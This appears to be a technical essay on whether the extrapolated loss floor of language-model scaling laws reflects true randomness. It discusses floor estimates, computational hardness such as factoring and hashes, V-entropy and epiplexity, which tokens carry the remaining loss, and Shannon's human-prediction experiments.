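| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Extrapolated floor, educational web text, short context | 0.593 bits per byte | 0.59 |
| Zhong and colleagues | One model's loss on Reddit stories | 2.56 nats per token | 0.9–1.2 |
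| De Giuli | English with about 100 characters of context | 1.3 bits per character | about 1.3 |

The tokenizer explains part of the spread. If DeepMind's tokens averaged three bytes instead of four, its floor of 1.69 nats per token would be 0.81 bits per byte.

The choice of text matters at least as much. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B on their 2026 passages and on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019. Its loss was 0.395 nats per byte on the 2026 passages and 21% higher on C4, at 0.479, though both are samples of web prose. Stories and poems would widen the gap further. English has no single floor, and a developer who adds more code or fiction to the training text also changes the floor.

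Extra context can lower the average entropy of the next token but never raise it. Kimi-K2-Base has a loss of 0.49 bits per byte on the 2026 passages and 0.64 on the educational pages with short contexts. The two sets differ in text as well as context, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from each. Still, a floor for 512 bytes of context, which is less than a page, is weak evidence of how low the loss can go for a model that can read a whole book before it predicts the next word.

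The estimated floor also depends on the formula fitted to the losses. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that their law, Farseer, fits the losses of real models significantly better than Chinchilla's. Other researchers keep Chinchilla's form but raise the sum of the parameter and data terms to a further power. Any such change alters how the curve bends beyond the measured range, where the floor is extrapolated.

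Even with the formula settled, different floors can fit almost equally well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on 78 combinations of size and training length for their small models. With the floor at 0.593 bits per byte, the curve had a root-mean-square error of 0.0193 bits. With the floor at 0.638, the error was 0.0200. When they fitted the floor instead of fixing it, the curve matched the runs slightly better but was no better at predicting sizes left out of the fit.

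Mlodozeniec and Frei show that, even for a simple one-variable law, changes in the other constants can offset a change in the floor, so a wide range of combinations fit almost equally well. They also applied the usual Chinchilla procedure to four published sets of runs, including those of Chinchilla and Llama 3, and searched for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one it returned. At 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set, the highest and lowest curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Part of this spread arose because the usual procedure had missed the best fit. But in a test on artificial data, even two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75.

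Scaling laws can nevertheless predict the next model's loss very well. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of openly released models. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens. The Marin team published a forecast of its final loss in advance, based on smaller runs that used 300 times less computation. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

This doesn't contradict Mlodozeniec and Frei, although Delphi was one of their four sets. A curve can accurately predict the loss at the next scale and still be wrong about the limit that loss approaches. Loss changes so slowly at large scale that a small gap between two curves corresponds to a very large gap in computation. Under the Chinchilla refit, going from 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens to a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about 300 times more computation and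 lowers the loss by only 5%.

Models have already gone below one estimated floor. In one comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use an earlier estimate of 0.437 nats per byte for C4, but GLM-4.5-Base has a loss of 0.417 on that text and DeepSeek-V3-Base has 0.430. The estimate may have been too high, or the models may have memorised some of the pages, which have been public since 2019. A model's loss on a memorised page can be close to zero, however unpredictable the page was when someone wrote it.

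### How a small error in the floor grows

The reducible loss is a small difference between two larger numbers. If we know a model's loss exactly, then

relative error in the reducible loss = error in the floor ÷ (loss − floor)

As a model's loss approaches the floor, uncertainty about the floor becomes a larger share of the reducible loss. In the Chinchilla refit, the floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats. That is about a fifth of the 0.16 nats of reducible loss for the model with 70 billion parameters, and about half of the 0.06 nats for the trillion-parameter model.

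The figures for 2026 web text are even more sensitive to the floor. Raising it by 5%, from 0.317 to 0.334 nats per byte, removes all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's reducible loss. Lowering it by 18%, to 0.260, multiplies the reducible loss by about 4.5.

This uncertainty carries over to predictions that depend on the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculated how large Pythia models would have to be before pooling two of them beat a single model with their combined parameter count. Across their range of floors, each of the two models would need from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters.

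Better models will lower the upper bound on the irreducible loss, since the irreducible loss can't be higher than the lowest loss a model has achieved on fresh text. They can't raise the lower bound in the same way, because a model that stops improving may have reached the irreducible loss or may lack the parameters, training text or method to go further.

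## Is the estimated floor true randomness?

A scaling-law fit puts all the loss that did not shrink as the models grew into a single constant. Three very different kinds of loss can end up there:

- Open choices. The context leaves the next token unsettled, as before a coin toss or where two words would do equally well.
- Hard computation. The context settles the next token, but only through a calculation that networks of this kind can't carry out.
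- Rare skills. These networks could learn to predict the token, but the skill it needs comes up so seldom that no model in the fit has picked it up.

Only open choices count as entropy. Suppose that in one body of text open choices add 1.5 bits per token to the loss, hard computation adds 0.1 and rare skills add 0.05, while in another open choices add 1.65 bits and the other two add nothing. If the texts are otherwise alike, every model in the fit will have the same loss on both, so the estimated floor will be 1.65 bits per token for both. But a better predictor could get 0.15 bits below that floor on the first text and could not get below it on the second.

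Theories of scaling usually take the constant to be entropy. Majumdar derives a law in which it is the uncertainty that even a perfect model would have because the input lacks information. Arora and Goyal also treat it as the entropy of language, and they explicitly assume that the model learns the distribution of language perfectly as the model and its data grow together without limit. Fits to finite networks can't test that assumption. Arora and Goyal calculate that the excess loss roughly halves each time the parameters and the data both grow tenfold. Any loss in the constant that comes from hard computations or unlearned skills is also excess loss, but it would not halve.

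The estimated floor could hide many rare skills. Larger models could learn 4,000 skills that each save 10 bits on one token in a million, and this would lower the loss by only 0.04 bits per token, about one standard error of the floor in the Chinchilla refit.

### Prime factors and hashes

Cryptography provides the clearest cases of hard computation, such as web pages that print a long number followed by its two prime factors. Suppose the number has 617 digits and each prime is 1,024 bits long. With unlimited computation, a model would have to guess only the order of the primes, so the entropy of the primes given the number is at most 1 bit.

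No known method factors a well-chosen number of this size in a reasonable time. There are about 2^1013 primes of that length, so a predictor that has to guess the first prime loses about 1,013 bits over some 300 digits. The size of the product usually rules out enough candidates to save a bit or two. Given the product and roughly the first half of the prime's digits, a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 recovers the rest, so a predictor that ran it between digits would lose about 500 bits. Finding the other prime then takes one long division, which is instant on a laptop but may be too much for a single forward pass.

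| Predictor | Approximate loss on the two primes |
|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | at most 1 bit |
| A computer running the best known methods between digits | 500 bits |
| A network that can divide but not factor | 1,000 bits |
| A network that can do neither in one forward pass | 2,000 bits |

The loss also depends on the order of the numbers on the page, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If the primes come first, a predictor that can multiply loses about 2,000 bits on them and nothing on the product. If the product comes first, it loses about 2,000 bits on the product, which looks much like any other long number, and then another 1,000 on the primes. The entropy of the whole page is about 2,000 bits in either order.

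Sometimes a single discovery makes such digits predictable. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of primes, records that Eric Lu factored the 260-digit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, breaking a record set in February 2020. RSA-260 determines its larger factor, so the factor's entropy given RSA-260 was always zero. Yet before the factorisation, even a predictor that used Coppersmith's method would have lost about 200 bits on that factor. The catalogue now prints all 130 digits, so a model that memorised the page would lose almost nothing.

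Hashes are a milder case. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the hash of a password, but the only general way to recover the password from its hash is to guess passwords and hash each guess. Suppose a page lists hashes with the passwords beside them. If a password consists of eight characters drawn at random from the 94 on a keyboard, a model that has to answer at once has a loss of about 52 bits on it. Graphics cards can try all 6 quadrillion candidates in days, so a predictor with that much time would have no loss. The loss on a common password is small even without a search, because its hash appears on many pages and a model can memorise the pair.

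### Entropy for a limited predictor

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of entropy that depends on who is predicting. They start from a set V of allowed predictors, such as all networks of a certain design. The V-entropy of the next token is the lowest expected loss that predictors in V can reach:

V-entropy of Y given X = lowest average of −log f(Y given X), over all f in V

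If V contains every possible function, V-entropy is ordinary entropy. Removing predictors from V can raise V-entropy but never lower it. The usable information in a context is how much V-entropy falls when the predictor is given that context.

For example, an encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information in Shannon's sense, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But the encrypted message is almost useless to a program that works out the topic of English text. Decrypting it therefore creates usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory processing a message can never add information about its topic.

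With V-entropy, a model's loss splits into three parts:

loss = entropy + (V-entropy − entropy) + (loss − V-entropy)

The entropy part of the loss comes from open choices, and the gap between V-entropy and entropy comes from hard computation. The rest of the loss is what the same kind of network could still learn, including rare skills. For example, two primes given their product have an entropy of at most 1 bit, but their V-entropy is about 1,000 bits for a network that can divide but not factor.

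At best, a scaling-law fit approaches the V-entropy of the kind of network that people train. A network with no limit on its size could store a table of every product and its factors, but no fit includes a network nearly that large. Training may also fail to reach the V-entropy. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses ordinary cross-entropy training to look for the best predictor in V, but *Data Checklist* (2024) cautions that with neural networks this training does not necessarily find it. A model's expected loss is therefore an upper bound on V-entropy, which is an upper bound on entropy.

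Finzi and colleagues limit the predictor's running time instead. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset within T steps, and choose the one with the smallest value of

length of the program + expected loss on the data

with both in bits. They call the loss of the chosen program the time-bounded entropy of the data. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a predictor with that much time can extract. With a larger T, epiplexity typically grows and time-bounded entropy falls, as patterns that were too expensive to use become affordable.

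Data can have much higher time-bounded entropy than ordinary entropy. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the entropy of the output is 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy for any efficient predictor is close to its full length, here nearly a million bits, and that its epiplexity is close to a small constant. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, as modern cryptography does. A language model trained on the output would have a flat loss curve, even though almost all of the loss is reducible in principle.

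### Flat loss curves on predictable data

Finzi and colleagues produced such a curve with much simpler data. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A rule with eight entries sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row determines the answer, so the answer's entropy given that row is zero whatever the rule.

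Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and the models soon predicted it almost perfectly. Under rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, the loss kept falling slowly with more computation. Under rule 30, whose patterns look chaotic, the loss hardly fell. Anyone who saw only the rule 30 curve would conclude that the data was random.

The calculation the models failed to learn takes only 48 × 64 = 3,072 look-ups in a table of eight entries. A likely reason is that the look-ups must happen in sequence, and a forward pass has a fixed number of steps. In a separate experiment with rule 30, a model that had to predict only 8 steps ahead brought its loss down to the entropy. When it had to infer the earlier row from the later one, its loss stayed above the entropy.

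A model that wrote out each row in turn could spread the 48 steps over many forward passes. Written reasoning may therefore remove loss that comes from computation too hard for a model that answers at once. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of a model's predictions to measure "aleatoric" uncertainty, the kind that no further training could remove. This entropy fell on average as the models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics and logic problems. The models always wrote the most likely token, so the question alone determined every step, and the steps added no information in Shannon's sense.

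Finzi and colleagues found a similar effect in human data. They trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which the model could work out by following the moves. The other gave the position first, so the model had to infer how the players got there. The position-first format had higher time-bounded entropy, even though both formats contain exactly the same information. It also had higher epiplexity, which means the models learned more from the format they predicted worse. At small computing budgets the difference vanished, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns that both formats share.

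### One token per context

Automata and chess have known rules, but nobody knows the true distribution of ordinary text, and Arora and Goyal's point that the corpus alone can't reveal the excess loss applies to all of it. Nearly every long context occurs only once, followed by one token. If a model gave that token a probability of one in a thousand, we can't tell from a single occurrence whether the true probability was also one in a thousand or was nearly 1.

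People can't always make the judgement that Arora and Goyal call for, because nobody can look at a string of digits and tell whether it came from coin tosses or a good pseudorandom generator. Researchers have instead tried to separate knowable from random tokens by comparing models with each other.

### A larger model in place of the truth

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, 2024) used a larger model as a proxy for the true distribution. They found tokens that a small model was uncertain about and ran the larger model on the same text. If the larger model was confident, they counted the small model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. If the larger model was also uncertain, they called the token "aleatoric-like", meaning roughly random.

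They then tested whether the small model's internal activations already reflect this difference. For tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from those activations alone whether the larger model's entropy was near zero or also between 2 and 3 bits. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended.

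The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe ranks a random token from the confident group above a random one from the uncertain group. Guessing gives 0.5. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the probe scored 0.94 when the larger model was LLaMA 30B and 0.93 when it was LLaMA 65B. The small model's own entropy scored only 0.54. Probes trained on Wikipedia also worked on code, scoring about 0.8 for the LLaMA models but 0.67 for a pair of smaller Pythia models.

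These scores come from a simplified test, with equal numbers of the two kinds of token and none in between. When the intermediate tokens were included, the 7B/65B probe's accuracy dropped from 85% to about 75%. Even so, the small model's activations clearly contain information about which of its uncertainties a larger model would resolve.

Most of what the larger model resolved came from knowledge rather than inference. Where it was nearly certain and the small model wasn't, the tokens tended to be dates, names and technical terms. Someone who has read more will predict these better without reasoning any better. Memorising a passage also makes the larger model confident, even if the author could have chosen other words.

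The group labelled as random is even more mixed. Ahdritz and colleagues describe it as a catch-all that also contains tokens that neither model has learned to predict. They expect larger models to find patterns in text that looks random even to people, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms. If so, a token could count as random when the standard is a 30B model and as knowable when the standard is a better one.

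They also tried a test that needs no larger model. They completed the text with one of the small model's own guesses, put that copy before the original text, and checked whether the small model repeated the guess. A model should copy the answer to a question of fact but not the continuation of an open-ended sentence. The test gave AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models and failed on Pythia.

Even a reliable version would not distinguish inference from copying. A model could sensibly copy the result of a particular coin toss from an earlier document, because the result is fixed once the coin has landed, but nobody could have inferred that result from the text before it.

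### Disagreement between models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare models of the same size rather than larger and smaller ones. If several separately trained models disagree about a token, at least some of them must be wrong, so disagreement is evidence of reducible loss. They pool the predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, then convert the results back to probabilities that add up to one. The pooled prediction has a lower loss than the models have on average, and the difference measures part of their reducible loss. It leaves out any loss above the floor that remains after pooling.

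Suppose the context guarantees that a coin landed heads. One model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, so their losses are 0.15 and 1 bit, an average of 0.58. Pooling their predictions gives heads a probability of 0.75, with a loss of 0.42 bits. The visible part of the average loss is the 0.16 bits that pooling removes, and the invisible part is the 0.42 bits that remain. If both models had given heads a probability of 0.5, the visible part would be zero and the invisible part 1 bit, and their predictions would be identical to those of two perfect models for a fair coin.

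In practice, most of the reducible loss is invisible. With the floor at 0.334 nats per byte, the highest value the researchers consider, the visible share ranges from about 5% for the smallest models to about 15% for the largest models trained from different random starting points. A lower floor reduces the visible share. For the largest Delphi models, with 9.7 billion parameters, it is 14% with the highest floor and 9% with the lowest.

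Both parts shrink as models grow, but the visible part shrinks more slowly. For pairs of Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters would reduce the visible part by 24% and the invisible part by 47%. The visible share therefore tends to rise with model size, though how fast depends on the floor.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also sorted tokens by difficulty, using the entropy of a fixed reference model's predictions. Among Pythia models, disagreement faded more slowly on the harder tokens, which made up a growing share of the remaining disagreement. This could reflect difficult inferences that models are gradually learning, but it could also happen when there is nothing to infer. A token with many plausible continuations also counts as hard by this measure, and separately trained models can differ about the exact odds for a long time.

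The amount of disagreement also depends on how the models were trained. In experiments with small models, two that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than two trained separately. Both pairs predicted the same text, so the text had not become any more random. Models with the same design and similar training data can also share errors, and pooling them won't reveal those errors.

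Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also used a stronger model as the reference to estimate the reducible loss in individual contexts, so their estimates for single tokens have the same blind spot as those of Ahdritz and colleagues.

### Tokens that both methods miss

The table shows how each method would treat four tokens that a small model fails to predict, if both worked as intended.

| Token | Entropy given the context | Larger model | Separately trained models | Apparent kind |
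|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known name that the small model has not learned | near zero | confident | often disagree | knowable |
| A coin toss | 1 bit | uncertain | agree on even odds | random |
| A digit early in a large prime factor | near zero | uncertain | agree that many digits are about equally likely | random |
| A detail that follows from clues no current model can combine | near zero | uncertain | agree on similar odds | random |

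Both methods classify a token as random if no existing model can infer it. If no person can infer it either, human judgement can't correct the label. The methods can therefore find tokens that need better knowledge or better inference than a given small model has, but they can't count the tokens that need superhuman inference, so finding few of them would not be evidence that few exist.

We can't get the missing count from the invisible part of the loss, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure that part upward from the fitted floor. They name uncertainty about the floor as the most important limitation of their results. If the floor already includes loss from hard computation, the invisible part also leaves that loss out.

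In a few cases, we know that the earlier text determines a token even though nobody can work it out. A number provably has only one set of prime factors, for example, so one could search a corpus for products followed by their prime factors and count them. But in a patient's case notes or a report of an experiment, nobody knows how much of the outcome the earlier text determines.

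## Which tokens carry the remaining loss?

A model with an average loss of 2 bits per token predicts most tokens almost perfectly and loses many bits on a minority. The evidence so far suggests that most of these high-loss tokens are choices that the preceding text leaves open, such as which name a character gets or how the next sentence begins. If they were mostly conclusions that are hard to reach, training would put strong pressure on the model to get better at inference.

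### Many cheap tokens and a few costly ones

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn skills in discrete units called quanta. It reports the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The tokens came from test text in the Pile, a mixed collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but these tokens added very little to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, depending on the size of the model.

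Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, 550 have a loss of 0.1 bits each, 300 have a loss of 2 bits each and 150 have a loss of 7 bits each. The total is 1,705 bits, or about 1.7 per token. The lowest-loss tokens make up more than half of the text but only 3% of the total loss, while the 150 highest-loss tokens make up 62%.

The Pythia models are old and small. They were trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. Researchers have since studied stronger models, but they measured other things. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) plotted the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions on web pages. The entropy varied widely and was above 5 in a noticeable number of contexts. If the unit is nats, an entropy of 5 is equivalent to a choice among about 150 equally likely tokens.

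*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) compares the average entropy of OLMo 2 models' predictions with their average loss, for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The two were equal at the end of pretraining, so the models' average loss was what their own probabilities implied. This would be unlikely if confident mistakes made up much of the loss. We can't tell from this whether a better reasoner would have been less uncertain.

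There seems to be no published breakdown of loss by token for a model near the current frontier. The larger Pythia models had more tokens with near-zero loss, so the loss of today's best models may be concentrated in even fewer tokens. The distribution of loss across tokens also depends on the tokenizer. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words, and the model that used it had fewer tokens with very low loss and far fewer with very high loss.

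Rare words have a higher loss individually, but common words account for most of the total. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) trained models with 85 million parameters on educational web pages. The average loss on the 20,000 rarest words was 11 to 13 nats, or 16 to 19 bits, but the 2,500 most common words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss, about the same as their share of the text. Even "the" adds 3 bits of loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/8 because the author could just as well have begun a different phrase.

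### Tokens whose loss stays high

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) followed individual tokens through training. They took TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it further on 15 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics. After every billion tokens they measured its loss on the same 320,000 or so validation tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by how much the line rose or fell.

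| Course of the loss | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low | changes by at most 0.2 and ends no higher than the average | 51% |
| Falls | drops by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Rises | increases by more than 0.2 | 12% |
| Stays high | changes by at most 0.2 and ends above the average | 11% |

Lin and colleagues think the tokens whose loss stayed high are probably random. They also found that most tokens whose loss kept fluctuating came from messy text, such as timetables, bibliographic references and gibberish, though some were conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks in normal prose. A loss curve can't show whether a token is random or needs a skill TinyLlama lacks, so the 11% may contain both kinds.

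The researchers then trained on only some of the tokens. They first trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of curated mathematics, part of it written by GPT models. For each token on the web pages, they subtracted the reference model's loss from that of the model being trained. Only the 60% of tokens with the largest difference contributed to the gradient (70% for a larger model, Mistral 7B). The other tokens stayed in the context. The scores below are for GSM8K and for MATH, which has harder problems.

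| Model | Tokens used for the gradient | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | all | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| TinyLlama | selected | 29.8% | 14.0% |
| Mistral 7B | all | 42.9% | 22.2% |
| Mistral 7B | selected | 66.9% | 31.0% |

Most of the gain depended on the curated mathematics, which steered the model toward text that resembled good worked solutions. In another experiment, the reference model was trained on the same web pages as the main model, and the selection only dropped tokens that the reference model predicted poorly or with low confidence. Removing this noise raised TinyLlama's score only from 6.3% to 7.1% on GSM8K and from 2.6% to 5.0% on MATH. Lin and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and they suggest that very large models may learn to concentrate on useful tokens without help.

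We can learn little about superhuman inference from these results. The selected tokens were those on which a reference model of the same size had lower loss after a little extra training. If a token needed superhuman inference, both models would predict it poorly, the difference between their losses would be small, and the selection would tend to discard the token along with the noise.

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, also found that the hardest tokens were mostly noise. They compared models whose random starting parameters were larger or smaller. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model with smaller starting values did better on reasoning, scoring 7.6% on GSM8K against the other's 2.7%. They sorted 4 billion validation tokens into ten equal groups by the average loss of the two kinds of model. The better model's advantage was largest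 on moderately to highly difficult tokens. The hardest tokens were typically fragments or rare symbols that neither model could predict.

### Open choices in prose

Ahdritz and colleagues compare two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is" can continue in many natural ways, while the continuation of "Vänern is the largest lake in" depends almost entirely on knowing one fact. Models are also often unsure after a full stop, because the next sentence could be about nearly anything. Ahdritz and colleagues found that a small model's entropy correlated strongly with a larger model's, so larger models tend to be uncertain in the same places as smaller ones.

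An invented story might begin "On 14 March, Helen Marsh drove to Leeds." If every day of the year were equally likely, the date would add 8.5 bits to the loss. The name would probably add more, since there are thousands to choose from, and the destination several bits. Nothing earlier in the story determines any of them. Later mentions of Helen add very little, because the model can copy the name from the context.

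Names and dates in factual writing are different, because a predictor trained on enough text may have learned them. Reasoning rarely makes up for not having learned them. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested Gemma-4-12B on a large bank of facts, with and without up to 3,000 tokens of thinking before each answer. Thinking raised the share of facts classed as known in English from 10.0% to 11.7%, and about 75% were still classed as unknown.

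A real page shows the same mixture. Lin and colleagues reproduce a forum thread from their mathematics corpus about a couple who have a child every J years. Their oldest child is T years old, and the problem is to find how many children they will have when the next is born in two years. The answer, (T + 2)/J + 1, requires only school algebra. The page also shows that one member had written 4,566 posts and replied at 09:45. An unpredictable four-digit number adds about 13 bits to the loss, and an unpredictable minute of the day adds about 10. Two replies quote the whole question, and a model can predict nearly all of that text by copying.

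Open choices also contain some reducible loss, because a model has to learn how likely each option is. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) compared the 1-billion- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models on ordinary text, using the larger model's predictions in place of the unknown true distribution. Among contexts of similar estimated frequency, the two models' predictions differed more where the larger model spread probability over more continuations.

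In their theory's simplified network, when k tokens are equally likely to come next, storing their probabilities takes about k times as much capacity as storing a single certain answer. Late in training, the reducible loss is also about k times as high. So a model improves partly by learning, for example, how often writers begin a sentence with "However" instead of "But". This lowers the loss without improving the model's inference about the world, so even the reducible loss overstates how much that inference could improve.

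### Code, mathematics and formal proofs

The other kinds of text also mix free choices with consequences, though in different proportions. The table gives typical examples, not measured shares.

| Text | Cheap tokens | Costly open choices | Costly inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | word endings, repeated names | sentence openings, new names, wording | the culprit in a detective story |
| Code | closing brackets, variables already in use | new variable names, comments, the next feature | the line that fixes an obscure bug |
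| Mathematics | repeated symbols, routine algebra | the numbers in a problem, notation | the result of a long calculation |
| Formal proofs | required syntax, steps the goal dictates | labels, the order of independent steps | a construction that makes the proof work |

Comparing these domains by loss per token would be misleading. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured token lengths for 80 models, and the median was about 3.4 bytes for C++ code and 4.6 for news. A loss of 2 bits per token is therefore 0.60 bits per byte in C++ and 0.43 in news.

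In mathematics, the numbers that set up a problem often carry more loss than the solution. Take the passage "Let f(x) = x² − 6x + 5. Its derivative is 2x − 6, which is zero at x = 3, where f(x) = −4." Nothing before the 6 and the 5 determines them, so each carries about 3 bits of loss if all non-zero digits are equally likely. The later results follow from the function, and a model that gives each one a probability of 95% loses only 0.07 bits on it. Hang and colleagues show a similar derivation about a quadratic function, in which their better model did better on the derivative, the slope and the resulting critical point. Predicting those tokens requires inference that any calculus student can do.

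Although the 6 and the 5 are arbitrary, the model needs them to predict the rest. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that every token is both a prediction target and context for later tokens, but its loss measures only how well the model predicted it. A token that is impossible to infer can therefore still be essential for inferring later ones.

Failed inference can cause much of the loss on a hard calculation. In "4,817 × 6,293 = 30,313,381", the two factors add about 26 bits of loss if their digits are random. If a network gets the first two digits and the last digit of the product but guesses the other five, that adds another 17 bits. A person with a pencil could avoid those 17 bits by working out the product in a few minutes.

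The high-loss tokens in code are often free choices too, since many different programs do the same job, as Majumdar notes. But models also learn code later than ordinary prose. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked token losses in a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it trained on 300 billion tokens of mixed text. On average, loss fell first on books, papers and general web pages, then on mathematics, and then on explicit reasoning, question answering and code. It also tended to fall later on tokens that depended on more distant context. Part-way through training, code and reasoning may therefore make up a larger share of the reducible loss than of the total loss.

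A formal proof is one that a computer can check line by line. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one might write the numbers as a + a and b + b, then offer a + b as the number whose double is their sum. The choice of letters is arbitrary, but a + b follows easily from the goal. In a harder theorem, the corresponding step may be a construction that took mathematicians years to find. A high-loss token is most likely to mark the end of a hard inference at a step like this, although a theorem often has several proofs and the earlier text may not determine which one comes next.

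*Proof Perplexity* (2026) measures surprise per proof step and gives larger steps more weight. The average surprise is 10 bits if a predictor can only guess evenly among 1,024 possibilities, and zero if it recovers every step with certainty. A surprising step could still be an easy one to which the predictor happened to assign a low probability.

### Labelling tokens by the inference they need

No study appears to have labeled the tokens of ordinary text by the inference needed to predict them. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) comes closest, sorting tokens by role, such as symbolic mathematics or narration of the steps. However, it covers reasoning written by models, and a token's role does not indicate how hard the token was to infer.

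Researchers could build such a study from existing methods:

1. Collect text written after a strong base model's training data ended, and draw a random sample of tokens that cost the model more than 5 bits.
2. Measure the loss again after the model has searched reference works, and separately after it has reasoned in writing. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) already trains models to reason before predicting the next token of a text.
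3. Ask human experts for their own probabilities, with a fixed amount of time and fixed tools.
4. Reveal the token and ask other experts whether the context determined it.

The model probably lacked knowledge if searching lowered its loss on a token, and probably lacked inference if reasoning lowered it. The token would be a candidate for superhuman inference if reasoning brought the model's loss well below that of experts who had plenty of time.

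The sample would have to be large. Suppose a tenth of all tokens had a loss above 5 bits, and the researchers labelled 10,000 of these without finding any that required superhuman inference. They could be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 high-loss tokens required it, which is fewer than 3 in 100,000 of all tokens. At 10 bits each, such tokens could still add 0.0003 bits per token to the loss, about as much as one of the lapses in logic that Gwern describes.

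People would dispute many of the labels. Clues look much clearer once readers know who committed the murder, so the experts in the fourth step would probably overestimate how much the context determined the token. Reasoning can also help a model recall a fact, which would make missing knowledge look like missing inference. The human label would depend on the time allowed.

Many tokens also depend on both a fact that can be inferred and the writer's choice of words. Someone who correctly infers from a patient's notes that the patient got better would still lose 2 bits if the doctor was equally likely to write "improved", "recovered", "rallied" or "stabilised". Researchers could group words by meaning and score the group, but they would have to decide which words mean the same thing, such as whether "stabilised" belongs with "recovered".

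## Where do models already predict better than people?

Language models have predicted ordinary text better than people since about the time of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that was poor at reasoning. Models have also beaten people on some narrower tests where good prediction seems to need inference, such as telling the real result of an experiment from a false one.

### Guessing and betting on the next letter

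The first measurements of human prediction come from Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), which used a person as the predictor to estimate the entropy of English. The subject read part of a passage, then guessed the next character from 27 possibilities (the letters and the space) until the answer was right. When the subject had seen 100 characters of a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

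Counting guesses doesn't reveal how confident the subject was, so the game gives only a range for the entropy. Suppose the first guess is right 75% of the time and the second guess is right the rest of the time. Perhaps the odds were 75 to 25 at every letter, which makes the entropy 0.81 bits. Or perhaps half the letters were certain and the other half were even choices between two. The guesses would look the same, but the entropy would be only 0.5 bits. If q(i) is the share of letters found on the i-th guess, the two bounds are

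lower bound = sum of i × (q(i) − q(i+1)) × log i

upper bound = sum of q(i) × log 1/q(i)

Shannon used one subject's predictions to bound the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal predictor, though rough calculations persuaded Shannon that it held anyway. The entropy could be as low as 0.6 only if every letter were either certain or an even choice among a few options, with no uneven odds such as 75 to 25.

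Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, tried to narrow the range by having a compression program play the same game. The program's loss was known, so Mahoney could see where it fell between the bounds. It was always more than 60% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one, and this fraction fell as the program improved. Mahoney concluded that the entropy of English is probably below about 1.1 bits per character.

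Betting reveals confidence directly. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, had people divide their capital among the 27 characters before each one appeared. The stake on the right character paid 27 for 1, and the others were lost. If the subject starts with one unit,

bits per character = (1 − log₂₇(final capital) ÷ number of characters) × log₂ 27

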